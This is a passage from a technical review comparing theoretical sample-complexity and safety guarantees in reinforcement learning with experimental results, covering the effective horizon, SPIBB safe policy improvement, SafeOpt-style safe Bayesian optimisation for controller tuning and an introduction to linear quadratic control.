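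The jump at 100 steps occurs because Laidlaw and colleagues count a task as solved only if the learner gets the best possible score. PPO made 12 of a possible 13 crossings in the 100-step game and 24 of a possible 25 in the 200-step game. An engineer who would accept one crossing fewer than the maximum would call both runs successful. Theorems of the SAH³/ε² kind allow for such a shortfall through ε, but the bounds in this study don't, so part of the 10³⁰ comes from requiring the maximum score.

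GORP has to work out each step of the game separately, so bounds based on the data it needs also don't account for what a neural network gains from similar situations. In a 30-step version of Pong, the effective horizon gives a bound of about 5 billion steps and GORP took 84 million, but PPO needed only 141,000. The researchers suggest that PPO and DQN learn once how to hit the ball and reuse the skill in every rally.

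### Using the measure to make a design decision

Even an inaccurate bound could help an engineer if it predicted the effect of a change. Reward shaping is a common change that adds small rewards for progress, such as moving closer to the goal or opening a door. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks and compared the predicted change in steps with the actual change. They included only tasks that the learner could solve both with and without shaping.

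The worst-case, covering-length and optimistic-exploration bounds do not depend on rewards, so they predict no change from shaping. The effective horizon's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the real changes for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The paper describes this as accurate, which seems generous. For PPO, the predicted change was typically off by a factor of 2.4, while assuming no change was off by a factor of only 1.3. The effective horizon gave some indication of which tasks would benefit most from shaping, but its error was usually larger than the benefit itself.

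### How far the results carry

The effective horizon is better for explaining why learning was fast than for forecasting how fast it will be. An engineer cannot calculate it for a new machine, because the calculation needs the complete table of states, actions and rewards. Anyone who has that table can compute the best policy directly instead of learning it. Building the table can also take far more work than learning the task. The ten-step version of the Atari game Road Runner has about 24 million states and 18 actions, so its table has some 430 million entries, but PPO learned the task in 81,000 steps.

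The tasks are also short and deterministic, and their actions come from a short list, whereas a robot arm can move by any amount. The tables would be too large for full-length Atari games, so Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare the algorithms' scores on those. GORP outscored both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and outscored one of them in three more. This is encouraging for the idea behind the effective horizon, but there was no bound to compare with the data used. The main result is also somewhat circular, because the researchers noticed the regularity in BRIDGE, built the measure around it, and then tested the measure on BRIDGE.

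The most serious limitation for safe control is that none of the tasks has a safety constraint. PPO could walk into lava any number of times and lose only reward. GORP finds good actions by acting randomly for most of each episode, over thousands of episodes, which is harmless in a simulator but unacceptable on a warehouse floor. The 155 comparisons are therefore evidence about the data needed to find a good policy, but not about the data needed to stay within a safety limit during the search.

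### Adding chance

GORP learns a fixed list of actions, which soon fails if the same action can have different results. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the approach to handle chance. They changed the same 155 tasks so that each step had a 25% probability of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In more than half of the altered tasks, choosing each action as if all later actions would be random still earned at least 95% of the best possible return.

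SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning) plays episodes that follow the policy learned so far and then continue at random. Because it can't return to exactly the same state to try each action many times, it trains a neural network on these episodes to predict the total later reward for any state and action, including states it has never seen. If looking one step ahead is not enough, SQIRL adjusts the predictions by working backwards through up to k − 1 further steps. It then fixes the policy for the current step and moves on to the next.

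The accompanying theorem defines a new effective horizon, k + log_A(1/Δ²). Here Δ is the smallest difference, across all states and steps, between the value of the best action and that of the next-best one, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The bound is designed for the particular task but still partly reflects a worst case, because one near-tie in an unimportant part of the task can make it enormous.

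Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the bound on the number of steps needed is about k × T³ × A^(effective horizon) × D/ε, where D grows with the flexibility of the prediction method. For a task with T = 50 steps, A = 3 actions, k = 1, Δ = 0.1 and an accepted shortfall of ε = 0.05, the bound is about 750 trillion steps if D is 1 million, which is a plausible order of magnitude for a neural network. The experiments used at most 5 million steps per run.

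The published evidence for SQIRL compares algorithms with each other, but doesn't compare this bound with observations. SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 tasks, while PPO solved 96, DQN 76 and GORP 26. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed. The number of steps SQIRL needed had a rank correlation of 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while the correlation between PPO's and DQN's was 0.48. Each correlation covers only the tasks that both algorithms in the pair solved.

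These results support the explanation that random exploration works when a little lookahead is enough. They give weaker support for using SQIRL to plan data collection, because Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues searched separately on each task for the smallest number of episodes per round that worked. An engineer would also have to collect the episodes used in the failed attempts.

### Smaller problems, and several kinds of difficulty

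An earlier study worked with much smaller environments but included chance from the start. Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two reasons why a task may need a lot of data. Some states may be hard to reach, and the best policy may be hard to identify even from data that covers every state. They compared three measures that appear in theoretical bounds and that a computer can calculate efficiently:

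- the diameter, which is the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to travel between, using the best route
- the value norm, which measures how much chance affects the value of the next state
- the sum of 1/gap over all suboptimal actions, where the gap is the reward lost by taking that action once and then acting optimally

They compared the measures in grid worlds where the learner can move forward, turn left or turn right. They varied one property at a time and recorded how each measure grew. As a reference, they used the regret of a near-optimal learner tuned separately for each grid. They rescaled all the measures, so the results show how they scale but not their absolute size.

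No measure tracked the regret across all the environments. When the learner's commands took effect less often, the diameter rose much faster than the regret, because reaching a chosen state took much longer while choosing the best action mattered less. As the grid grew, the diameter rose almost linearly and the regret rose faster. The value norm fell as commands became less reliable, and it rose more slowly than the regret as the grid grew. The sum of 1/gap also underestimated the effect of states becoming harder to reach. An engineer who extrapolated from a pilot using any one of these measures could overestimate or underestimate the regret, depending on what changed between the pilot and the full task.

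Which tasks were hard also depended on the learner. In some grids made of connected rooms, a version of Q-learning had a normalised regret of 0.01, while PSRL, which plans with a randomly drawn model that fits its data, had 1.00. PSRL often hit the ten-minute limit on training time in tasks of this kind, so the difference partly reflects computing speed. Still, a bound that depends only on the environment implies the same difficulty for both learners.

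Experimenters have long tuned provably efficient learners, as Conserva and Rauber did. When outcomes involve chance, R-MAX needs a threshold, the number of times it must try an action in a state before it treats its estimate as reliable. Under Hoeffding's inequality, for example, estimating an average later reward between 0 and 10 to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 tries of one action in one state. In the 2000s, Alexander Strehl and Michael Littman tested R-MAX and their own MBIE (model-based interval estimation), which uses confidence intervals instead of a fixed threshold. They chose R-MAX's threshold and the width of MBIE's intervals by trial and error, because the values in the proofs would have kept both algorithms exploring for far too long.

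Tuning the threshold this way shows that the algorithm's basic idea works with much less data than the proof requires, but it removes the guarantee, because the theorem covers only the cautious threshold. Finding a good threshold also means running the learner repeatedly on the task to see which values fail, and someone with a dangerous machine is trying to avoid those failures.

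## Simulation studies of improving a policy from logged data

A machine already in service produces data without any new experiments. The warehouse engineer might have a year of logs from a hand-written controller and want a better one, without letting a learner try out actions on the floor. Researchers call this problem safe policy improvement. The learner receives a fixed dataset and the baseline policy that collected it. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a policy whose average return (total discounted reward) is no more than ζ below the baseline's. (Here ζ is a permitted loss, not the Slater gap.)

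Under this narrow definition of "safe", a new controller that hits a shelf once a week meets the requirement if the old one hit a shelf just as often.

### How SPIBB works

The obvious method is to estimate the transition probabilities from the logs and compute the best policy for the estimated model. These estimates are unreliable for actions that the baseline rarely took. If the logs contain a single attempt at a risky shortcut, and it happened to work, the estimated success rate is 100%.

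Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, proposed a method called SPIBB that falls back on the baseline wherever data are scarce. It has four steps:

1. Count how often each state-action pair appears in the dataset.
2. Mark a pair as uncertain if its count is below a threshold, N∧.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the data.
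4. Find the best policy for the estimated model, but give each uncertain action exactly the probability that the baseline gave it. The rest of the probability goes to the best of the well-sampled actions.

The paper illustrates the last step with one state and four actions.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough data? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 10% | 10% | 0% |
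| 2 | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Action 4 looks best, but its estimate is based on too little data, so SPIBB leaves its probability at 20%. The relaxed version, which has no proof of safety, may use an uncertain action less often than the baseline did, but never more often.

### The threshold that the theorem requires

The SPIBB theorem gives the permitted loss for any threshold. Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, turn it round to give the threshold for a chosen loss:

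N∧ = 32V² ÷ (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2SA·2^S ÷ δ)

V is the largest possible return, γ the discount factor, and S and A the numbers of states and actions.

The main test of Laroche and colleagues is a 5 × 5 grid, with 25 states and 4 moves. A move goes in the chosen direction 75% of the time. Reaching the far corner earns 1 point, discounted by 0.95 per step, so V = 1. The baseline scores 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. Suppose a user accepts a loss of 0.1 with δ = 0.1. The paper doesn't work out the threshold for this case, but it is the product of four numbers:

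- 32, from constants in the proof
- 100, which is 1/ζ²
- 400, which is 1/(1 − γ)², because an error in the transition probabilities can affect about 20 later steps, and the formula squares this number
- about 25, from the logarithm

The resulting threshold is about 32 million samples of every state-action pair that SPIBB is to change. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 in their error bound is unnecessary. Removing it would reduce the threshold to 8 million.

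The grid experiments used thresholds between 5 and 100, and the largest dataset contained 10,000 runs. A score of 0.4 corresponds to reaching the goal in about 18 steps, so that dataset had roughly 200,000 steps. With a threshold of 32 million, SPIBB would have marked every state-action pair as uncertain and met the guarantee only by returning the baseline unchanged.

With a threshold of 20, the theorem limits the loss to about 126 points, minus any improvement the estimated model predicts (at most 1 point). The baseline has only 0.4 points to lose, so this bound is vacuous. Lowering the bound to 0.4 points would take about 2 million samples per pair.

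### What happened at the small thresholds

Laroche and colleagues wrote the environment themselves, so they could measure the true return of any policy. They generated a dataset, trained a policy on it, recorded the return, and repeated this 100,000 times. They measured safety by the average return of the worst 1% of runs. This is a demanding test, since a guarantee with δ = 0.1 allows 10% of runs to miss the target. However, some of the worst runs can fall below the baseline even when their average is above it.

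Optimising the estimated model without restriction improved on the baseline on average, but the worst 1% of runs were very poor, sometimes even with large datasets, because some actions still appeared only once or twice. Relaxed SPIBB stayed above the baseline, as did standard SPIBB except for a slight shortfall when a low threshold was used with a dataset of only 10 runs. With a threshold of 20, both versions were safe and came close to the best policy on large datasets.

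The theorem also assumes that the baseline policy collected the data. When a random policy collected it instead, neither version was completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and datasets of 20 runs or fewer.

A harder test used randomly generated problems with 50 states and a baseline that was already close to optimal. Laroche and colleagues remark that losing half the distance between the baseline and the optimum is still a good result here. They also say that the theory predicts such a loss, but that is too strong, because at the threshold of 10 used in these tests, with δ = 0.1, the theorem would also allow a loss of more than 200 points in a task where the maximum return is 1.

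The theorem was more useful as a qualitative guide. It implies that rarely sampled pairs are the main danger and that a higher threshold gives more protection, and the experiments supported both points. It was less useful for choosing between the two versions, because the relaxed version was usually safer even though it has no guarantee.

SPIBB also worked in a setting the theorem doesn't cover, a simulated helicopter task with continuous positions and speeds. A neural-network version replaced exact counts with a measure of how many similar situations the data contained. With thresholds of 8 or more, the worst 10% of its runs did better than the worst 10% of the baseline's. An ordinary DQN trained on the same data did worse than the baseline on average.

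A rival method called RaMDP subtracts a penalty from the reward for rarely tried actions. For an action seen n times in the grid, the theory sets the penalty at about 100/√n, but the penalty that worked was 0.003/√n, about 33,000 times smaller. At 0.004/√n the penalty kept the learner from approaching the goal, and at 0.002/√n it had almost no effect.

### Guarantees and results on the same task

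SPIBB treats a state-action pair that is one sample short of the threshold as completely unknown. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaced the threshold with a budget for change in each state. Changing an action's probability uses more of the budget if the action has less data. A shift of 10 percentage points for an action seen 4 times uses as much of the budget as a shift of 50 points for one seen 100 times. This version, Soft-SPIBB, did better than SPIBB on average and in its worst runs.

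The proof that Nadjahi and colleagues' method is safe assumed a limit on how much more uncertain the next state-action pair can be than the current one. This assumption does not hold in general. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, give a simple counterexample in which an action leads to any of n states with equal probability. Each of those states has on average only 1/n as much data as the action, so its uncertainty is about √n times greater. In the random problems that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, they also found no case in which the assumption held for discount factors above 0.6.

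Scholl and colleagues then corrected the algorithm, proved the new version safe, and tested whether such guarantees are useful in practice. Their task was Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more the closer it floats to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. The task has 25 states and 5 actions. The baseline scores 29.5 and the best policy 43.1. They allowed a loss of up to 8 points from the baseline, which guarantees a score of at least 21.5.

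They left SPIBB out of this test because they calculated that it would have needed a threshold of about 1.8 million (the formula above gives about 2.1 million). When they had tuned SPIBB on the same task for performance alone, the best threshold was 7.

The table shows the average score of the worst 1% of 10,000 runs. It includes two versions of the corrected algorithm, one based on Hoeffding's inequality and one based on an inequality that accounts for how much the returns vary. DUIPI, an older method, estimates the uncertainty in its own predictions.

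| Steps in the dataset | Corrected, Hoeffding | Corrected, variance-based | Guaranteed score for both | DUIPI | DUIPI's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

Every bound held in every run, although the settings only called for 99%. The guaranteed score of 21.5 doesn't rise with more data, because the user fixes it in advance and the algorithm uses extra data to move further from the baseline. With a million steps, the algorithm gained 5.9 points over the baseline using the variance-based inequality and 2.6 using Hoeffding's.

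DUIPI's bound came within half a point of the result at a million steps, but it is not fully proven because it assumes that errors follow a normal distribution and ignores correlations between them.

### Reducing every outcome to a yes-or-no question

The term 2^S appears in the SPIBB formula because an action could lead to any of the S states, and the proof has to cover every subset of those states to estimate their probabilities together. The logarithm of 2^S is proportional to S, so the threshold grows roughly in proportion to the number of states.

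Wienhöft and colleagues remove this term by splitting each outcome into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the action led to state 1 and, if not, whether it led to state 2. Each question is like the toss of a biased coin, and together the answers give the same probabilities as before. The questions act as extra states, up to about S²A in total, but this number appears only inside the logarithm, and the last factor in the formula becomes ln(8S²A²/δ). The conversion is used only in the proof, so SPIBB itself doesn't change. A second version also replaces the general inequality with a more precise calculation for coin tosses.

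With 4 actions and the same settings as for the grid, the formulas give these thresholds per pair:

| States | Original | Yes-or-no questions | With the coin-toss calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 32 million | 17 million | 12 million |
| 100 | 100 million | 21 million | 16 million |
| 1,000 | 902 million | 27 million | 22 million |

The paper describes the first improvement as already tenfold at around 100 states, but its formulas give about fivefold. Wienhöft and colleagues call the remaining requirement of more than 10 million samples per pair "infeasible in practice". It remains this large because the new proof shrinks only the logarithm, and the other three factors still multiply to 1.28 million.

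Their experiments therefore also started from thresholds set by hand. For each one, they calculated the loss the original theorem permits, then found the smaller threshold at which the new theorems permit the same loss. On the grid, SPIBB with the smallest threshold began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data. This shows the benefit of a lower threshold but doesn't test the guarantee, since the permitted losses were still far too large to be useful.

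### Using more knowledge of the system

More recently, Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025), in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure*, reduced the data needed by adding information about the environment. They combine samples from state-action pairs known to share the same probabilities. If a robot's wheels slip equally often everywhere on a floor, for example, every move provides data about the probability of slipping. They also discard any action whose best possible outcome is worse than the worst outcome of an alternative, which requires no data. On some benchmarks, each technique cut the data needed by about a factor of 100.

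Combining samples lets one unlucky estimate affect many states. In three of the five environments, some of the worst runs fell further below the baseline than with standard SPIBB. In a rock-paper-scissors game, raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 reduced the problem. Engelen and colleagues note that all the losses were within the permitted amount, but in their taxi task that amount was about 2,895 points.

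*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) addresses the narrow meaning of "safe" by adding a shield, which removes actions with too high a risk of reaching an unsafe state. The user specifies the unsafe states and which transitions are possible. The method calculates a range for each transition probability from the data and judges each action by the worst case within those ranges.

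The simulations covered four benchmarks, each run 1,000 times, with SPIBB thresholds of 3 to 7. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

However, the shield's guarantee is weakest when the dataset is small. In one benchmark with 64 states and 4 actions, if each action has three possible results, 10 observations of an action leave a margin of about 0.7 on either side of each estimated probability. If no action then meets the risk limit, the shield allows the actions that come closest to meeting it, and the guarantee no longer applies. With small datasets, much of the benefit probably comes from what the user specified about the environment.

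Another approach is to test candidate policies statistically on the logs. *SNPL* (2025) accepts a candidate only if the lower confidence bounds on all its required improvements are above zero, and otherwise keeps the baseline.

### Choosing a threshold from a single dataset

As with R-MAX, the thresholds that worked for SPIBB came from trial and error, in this case over thousands of simulated datasets. The warehouse engineer has only one dataset and can't measure the new policy's true return without running it. She could build a simulator from her logs and test thresholds in it, but the simulator would be least accurate for the rare actions that cause the trouble.

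The simulated tasks also met the Markov assumption by design, but real logs may not. If a worker sometimes took over from the warehouse robot after noticing a spill that its sensors couldn't detect, the logs would include the worker's fast route past the shelves only when the floor was dry. A count of 10,000 successful trips would pass any reasonable threshold, but the estimate would still be wrong for a robot that can't detect the spill.

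## Experiments on tuning controllers without unsafe trials

The warehouse engineer may only need to tune her existing controller. Suppose her robot follows its lines but wobbles, and she thinks she can fix this by adjusting two settings: how hard the robot steers back toward the line, and how strongly it damps that correction. She can test a pair of settings by letting the robot drive for half a minute and scoring the result, but a bad pair could send it into a shelf. Unlike the researchers who tuned SPIBB in simulation, she can't find a workable level of caution by trial and error.

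Bayesian optimization suits controller tuning because it needs few trials. It fits a statistical model to the scores from earlier trials and uses the model to choose the next one. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, reviewed 110 papers that used the method on real hardware. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, adds a rule meant to keep every trial safe.

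### How SafeOpt chooses a trial

A trial counts as safe if the true score for its settings is at or above a fixed limit. The engineer has to supply at least one pair of settings that she already knows to be safe. SafeOpt then repeats five steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores so far. For every pair of settings on a grid, this gives a predicted score and a predicted deviation, which is small near past trials and large far from them.
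2. Draw a confidence band that reaches β predicted deviations above and below the prediction.
3. Extend the safe set. Take the lower edge of the band at a pair already in the set, and subtract the most that the score could fall on the way to a neighbouring pair. If the result is still no lower than the limit, add the neighbour.
4. Within the safe set, find the pairs that could be the best, and the pairs where a good result would allow the set to grow.
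5. Try whichever of these has the widest band.

The third step uses a Lipschitz constant, a bound on how steeply the score can change as the settings change. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, found this constant hard to specify and dropped it. Their version approves a pair if the lower edge of that pair's own band is at or above the limit. It also allows safety measures separate from the score, such as the distance to an obstacle.

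In both versions, if the true score lies inside the band everywhere, no trial is unsafe. (The original version also needs a valid Lipschitz constant.)

### The width of the band

Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017 that the band contains the true score at all settings and after every trial, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

β = B + R × √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R measures the noise in a single score. γ is the information gain, the most information that the trials so far could have given about the score function. It grows with the number of trials, but more and more slowly for common kernels.

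B limits how irregular the score function can be, as it does for the dynamics in ActSafe. Formally, B is an upper limit on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which contains the functions built by adding up weighted copies of the kernel, each centred on a different setting. The norm measures how much weight it takes to build a function. If the kernel is a bump of height 1, a function with a single peak of height 5 has a norm of 5, and one with two such peaks far apart has a norm of about 7.1. A function that is tall, or that rises and falls often, has a large norm. The norm also depends on the function's shape at settings where nobody has run a trial.

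B usually affects β most. With B = 10, R = 0.1, γ = 10 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives β ≈ 10.6. Making δ ten times smaller adds only 0.04 to β, while doubling B adds 10.

A band this wide can stop exploration. Suppose the predicted deviation at the starting pair is 0.1 after the first trial. With β = 10, the band extends 1 point below the prediction, so the predicted score must be more than 1 point above the limit before SafeOpt can approve any neighbour. With β = 2, a margin of 0.2 points is enough.

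Berkenkamp and colleagues warn that the theoretical value of β "may be impractically conservative for experiments", and they used β = 2 instead. Such shortcuts remove the guarantee, yet Fiedler, Menn and colleagues report in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) that all the implementations they knew of had used them. In the examples they list, β was fixed at 2, 3 or 4.

A fixed β roughly limits the risk of each trial, not of the whole run. If the Gaussian process describes the score correctly, a pair whose lower edge is exactly at the limit has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe with β = 2, 0.13% with β = 3 and 0.003% with β = 4. In the extreme case where all 30 trials are at the limit and their errors are independent, the chance of at least one unsafe trial is 50% with β = 2, 4% with β = 3 and 0.1% with β = 4.

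### Quadrotors and pendulums

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the position controller of a small commercial four-rotor drone. In the first test, each trial was a one-metre sideways move, scored over five seconds. The range allowed for the two settings included values certain to cause a crash, and the starting pair was stable but performed poorly. After 30 trials, SafeOpt had found settings that gave a fast, smooth response, and no trial had scored below the limit.

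A second test, with a different controller, ended in a serious crash. The only safety limit was on tracking error, and very aggressive settings tracked well until they amplified the sensor noise. The crash resulted from this inadequate definition of safety, which no value of β could have corrected. The researchers then added a limit on how fast the drone could rotate, and the next run stayed within both limits. So did a run in which the drone flew circles at 1 metre per second, and an extension of that run to 1.8 metres per second.

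SafeOpt can't cross unsafe settings to reach better ones. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, addressed this by monitoring the machine during each trial. Their method first learns the region of positions and speeds from which a safe controller can still recover. It then tries settings outside the safe set, and switches to the safe controller if the machine gets close to the edge of that region. They tested it with β = 3 on a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor-driven arm has to keep upright. In several runs the pendulum never fell, although the method cut short most of the trials outside the safe set.

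These experiments show that a narrow band can work on real machines, but they include too few runs to show how often it fails. The quadrotor study had four tuning runs without an unsafe trial, if the faster circles count as a separate run. Even if a method had an unsafe trial in 29% of runs, four runs in a row would be free of them about a quarter of the time.

### Unsafe runs in simulation

Fiedler and colleagues tested β = 2 on artificial score functions, where they could check every trial against the true function. They generated 100 random functions of one setting, each with a norm of exactly 10, and placed the safety limit slightly below each function's average so that only part of the range was safe. They gave SafeOpt the correct kernel and a valid Lipschitz constant calculated from the function. They ran it 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials, a random safe starting point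 and fresh noise in each run.

On one function, 2,862 of the 10,000 runs with β = 2 included an unsafe trial. The paper's text presents this function as an example, but its table shows it was the worst of the 100 functions.

| Safety rule | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 89% |
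| Full β, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 89% |
| Full β, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82% |
| Full β, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 77% |
| LoSBO (described below) | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 91% |

Final performance is how far the best settings found had climbed from the safety limit (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

The average failure rate of 3.95% is a fairer summary than the worst rate of 28.62%, and it isn't due to one outlier, since the other 99 functions still average 3.7%. However, the theorem guarantees a failure rate of at most δ, which was 1% here, for every function that meets its assumptions, so the worst function is the relevant one for judging the guarantee. With B = 2.5, the average is below 1%, but the worst function still has a 13% failure rate.

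It is unclear how far this result applies to real controllers. The researchers chose the norm of 10, and β = 2 might be safe for a real score function with a norm of 1. They also counted a score just below the limit the same as a disastrous one. A cautious kernel can partly make up for a small β, because the band's width is β times the predicted deviation. Berkenkamp and colleagues deliberately assumed that their second controller's score could change over very short distances, which keeps the predicted deviation large away from past trials. They later found this assumption conservative for the real drone.

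In other ways the simulated test was easier than reality, since an engineer rarely knows the right kernel. When Fiedler and colleagues told SafeOpt that the score varied four times more gradually than it did, even the full β with the correct norm failed. On the worst function, 943 of 10,000 runs included a violation. (The paper also gives an average of 12.57% for this test, which can't be right if the worst function failed in only 9.43% of runs.)

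### Which slack can safely go

Berkenkamp and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the number of trials SafeOpt needs to come within ε of the best settings that safe steps can reach. This bound is far looser than β, and ignoring it does no harm. With 1,000 reachable pairs of settings, noise of 0.1 and ε = 0.1, on a scale where scores typically vary by about 1, the bound is at least 7 million trials even if β is 2. The first quadrotor test took 30 trials. The proof has to allow for a case in which each long round of measurements adds just one pair to the safe set.

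An engineer who ignores the 7 million figure and stops after 30 trials loses some performance at worst, and doing so makes no individual trial more dangerous. The choice of β does affect safety, because β helps determine whether each trial goes ahead.

β also differs from SPIBB's threshold, which stayed mostly safe in simulation after researchers lowered it from millions to a few dozen or less. Much of that threshold came from general-purpose constants multiplied together. Most of β is B, which describes the score function itself, and in the simulations the functions really did have a norm of 10. Read through the formula, setting β to 2 amounts to a claim that the norm is below 2.

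SafeOpt's way of choosing trials makes an overly narrow confidence band more dangerous. It looks for settings where the band is wide, and these tend to lie at the edge of the safe set. If the band is too narrow in some region, SafeOpt counts dangerous settings there as safe and is likely to try them.

The full β is somewhat conservative. With the correct norm, a million runs produced no violations, although δ would have allowed 10,000. But on the worst function, reducing B from 10 to 2.5 was already too much, and an engineer could find that out only by running unsafe trials.

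### Keeping the norm, replacing it or estimating it

The smallest fix, which Fiedler and colleagues call Real-β-SafeOpt, is to calculate β from the trials actually run instead of using the information gain γ, a maximum over all possible sets of trials. Its results are in the rows labelled "full β" in the table. This change makes the formula easy to use and somewhat less cautious, but the formula still requires B. Even when B was set to the exact norm, 30% of runs never got started, and this rose to 68% when B was twice the norm.

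B is as hard to establish here as it is for ActSafe. Fiedler and colleagues went through the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would let an engineer calculate a number from ordinary engineering knowledge. Choosing a very large B for safety doesn't help much, because exploration stops. Nobody can say what counts as "very large" for a given machine, either.

Their second repair, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization), removes the norm from the safety rule. It needs the Lipschitz constant L and a bound E on the noise. After each trial, it approves every setting close enough to the tested one that the score cannot have dropped below the safety limit. For example, if the safety limit is 0, a trial scores 5, E is 0.5 and L is 10 points per unit, then every setting within (5 − 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.45 units is safe. The guarantee is certain rather than probabilistic,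 as long as L and E are correct. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to choose among approved settings, so users can adjust β freely to speed up learning.

In the simulations, LoSBO had no violations and the best final performance. But no theorem shows that it will find good settings, and the researchers could calculate L from functions they had written themselves. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) suggest that in practice L should come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation. Estimating it on the machine would require trials that must already be safe. Stenger and colleagues, who mention an application to car steering, also say that finding L is not trivial.

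The difficulty is greatest near instability. If a controller multiplies its error by 0.9999 at every step, almost none of the error is left after 100,000 steps. If a small change in settings raises the factor to 1.0001, the error grows about 22,000-fold over the same period. An L large enough to account for this difference may permit only tiny changes in settings everywhere else.

The noise limit can also fail. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) point out that most safe methods assume noise of constant size with few extreme values, an assumption many real systems don't meet. They instead estimate a noise limit from samples, and have tested this on a simulated robot arm.

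A third approach estimates the norm from the trials. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) uses a neural network to predict it, then checks the prediction against thousands of random functions that fit the data so far. The estimate must exceed the average norm of these functions by a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. In an example with a true norm of 1, the minimum allowed estimate fell from 5.71 after 5 samples to 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50, so the method is most cautious at the start.

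The guarantee assumes that the random functions have, on average, at least as large a norm as the real function. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption can be false, especially when the true norm is very large, the samples are few and the user has set too narrow a range for the random functions. On a real Furuta pendulum, PACSBO ran 15 trials without a failure.

In the follow-up *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues rank 1,000 random functions by norm and pick a value that more than 90% of them don't exceed. They also estimate separate norms for small regions around past trials, so that a steep change far from those trials doesn't slow learning near them. The estimate was too low for 2 of 200 test functions, but the test functions were generated in much the same way as the random ones. The theorem assumes that the real function's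 norm is drawn from the same distribution as the random functions' norms, and the researchers concede that nobody can sample from nature's distribution.

Even if that assumption holds, the paper's parameters guarantee only about an 89% chance (0.9 × 0.99) that the whole run is safe. The true chance could be higher, and all 30 trials on a real pendulum were safe. SafeOpt with a guessed norm did worse in the paper's simulations. It often broke the safety limit when the guess was too low, and usually explored little or stopped early when the guess was too high.

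| Method | What the user must still get right | Trials per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt with β = 2 | The kernel, and that 2 is wide enough | 30 (first quadrotor test) | No unsafe trial in 1 run |
| Real-β-SafeOpt | Kernel, noise level, Lipschitz constant, norm | 20 (simulated) | No violation in 1 million runs with the correct norm |
| LoSBO | Lipschitz constant, largest possible noise | 20 (simulated) | No violation in 1 million runs |
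| PACSBO | Kernel, noise level, random functions with large enough norms on average | 15 (pendulum) | No failure |
| 2025 follow-up | Kernel, noise level, random functions that represent the real one | 30 (pendulum) | No unsafe trial |

The repairs did not need noticeably more trials than the shortcut, at least when tuning one or two settings. However, some runs never start with them, and they rely on assumptions that the user can't easily check. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025), which tunes several machines at once, still requires a known upper limit on the norm. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) describes another alternative, which improved a real pendulum's controller over 20 trials, again without an unsafe one.

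## Linear control and designs from random samples

The engineer could also improve her wobbling robot without trying out settings on it. If she knew how steering changes its heading and its distance from the line, she could calculate a good controller. The simplest version of this problem is the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). It is simple enough that we can calculate a theorem's sample count, constants included, for the same system that researchers used in an experiment.

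In an LQR problem, n numbers describe the machine's state, x, and p numbers describe the control input, u. The next state is Ax + Bu plus random noise, where A and B are fixed matrices (tables of numbers). The cost of each step depends on the squares of the state and the input, so large deviations and large corrections both raise it. Given A and B, a standard formula gives the best controller, which multiplies the state by a fixed matrix K. A controller stabilises the machine if deviations die out instead of growing.

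### Estimating a model and allowing for its errors

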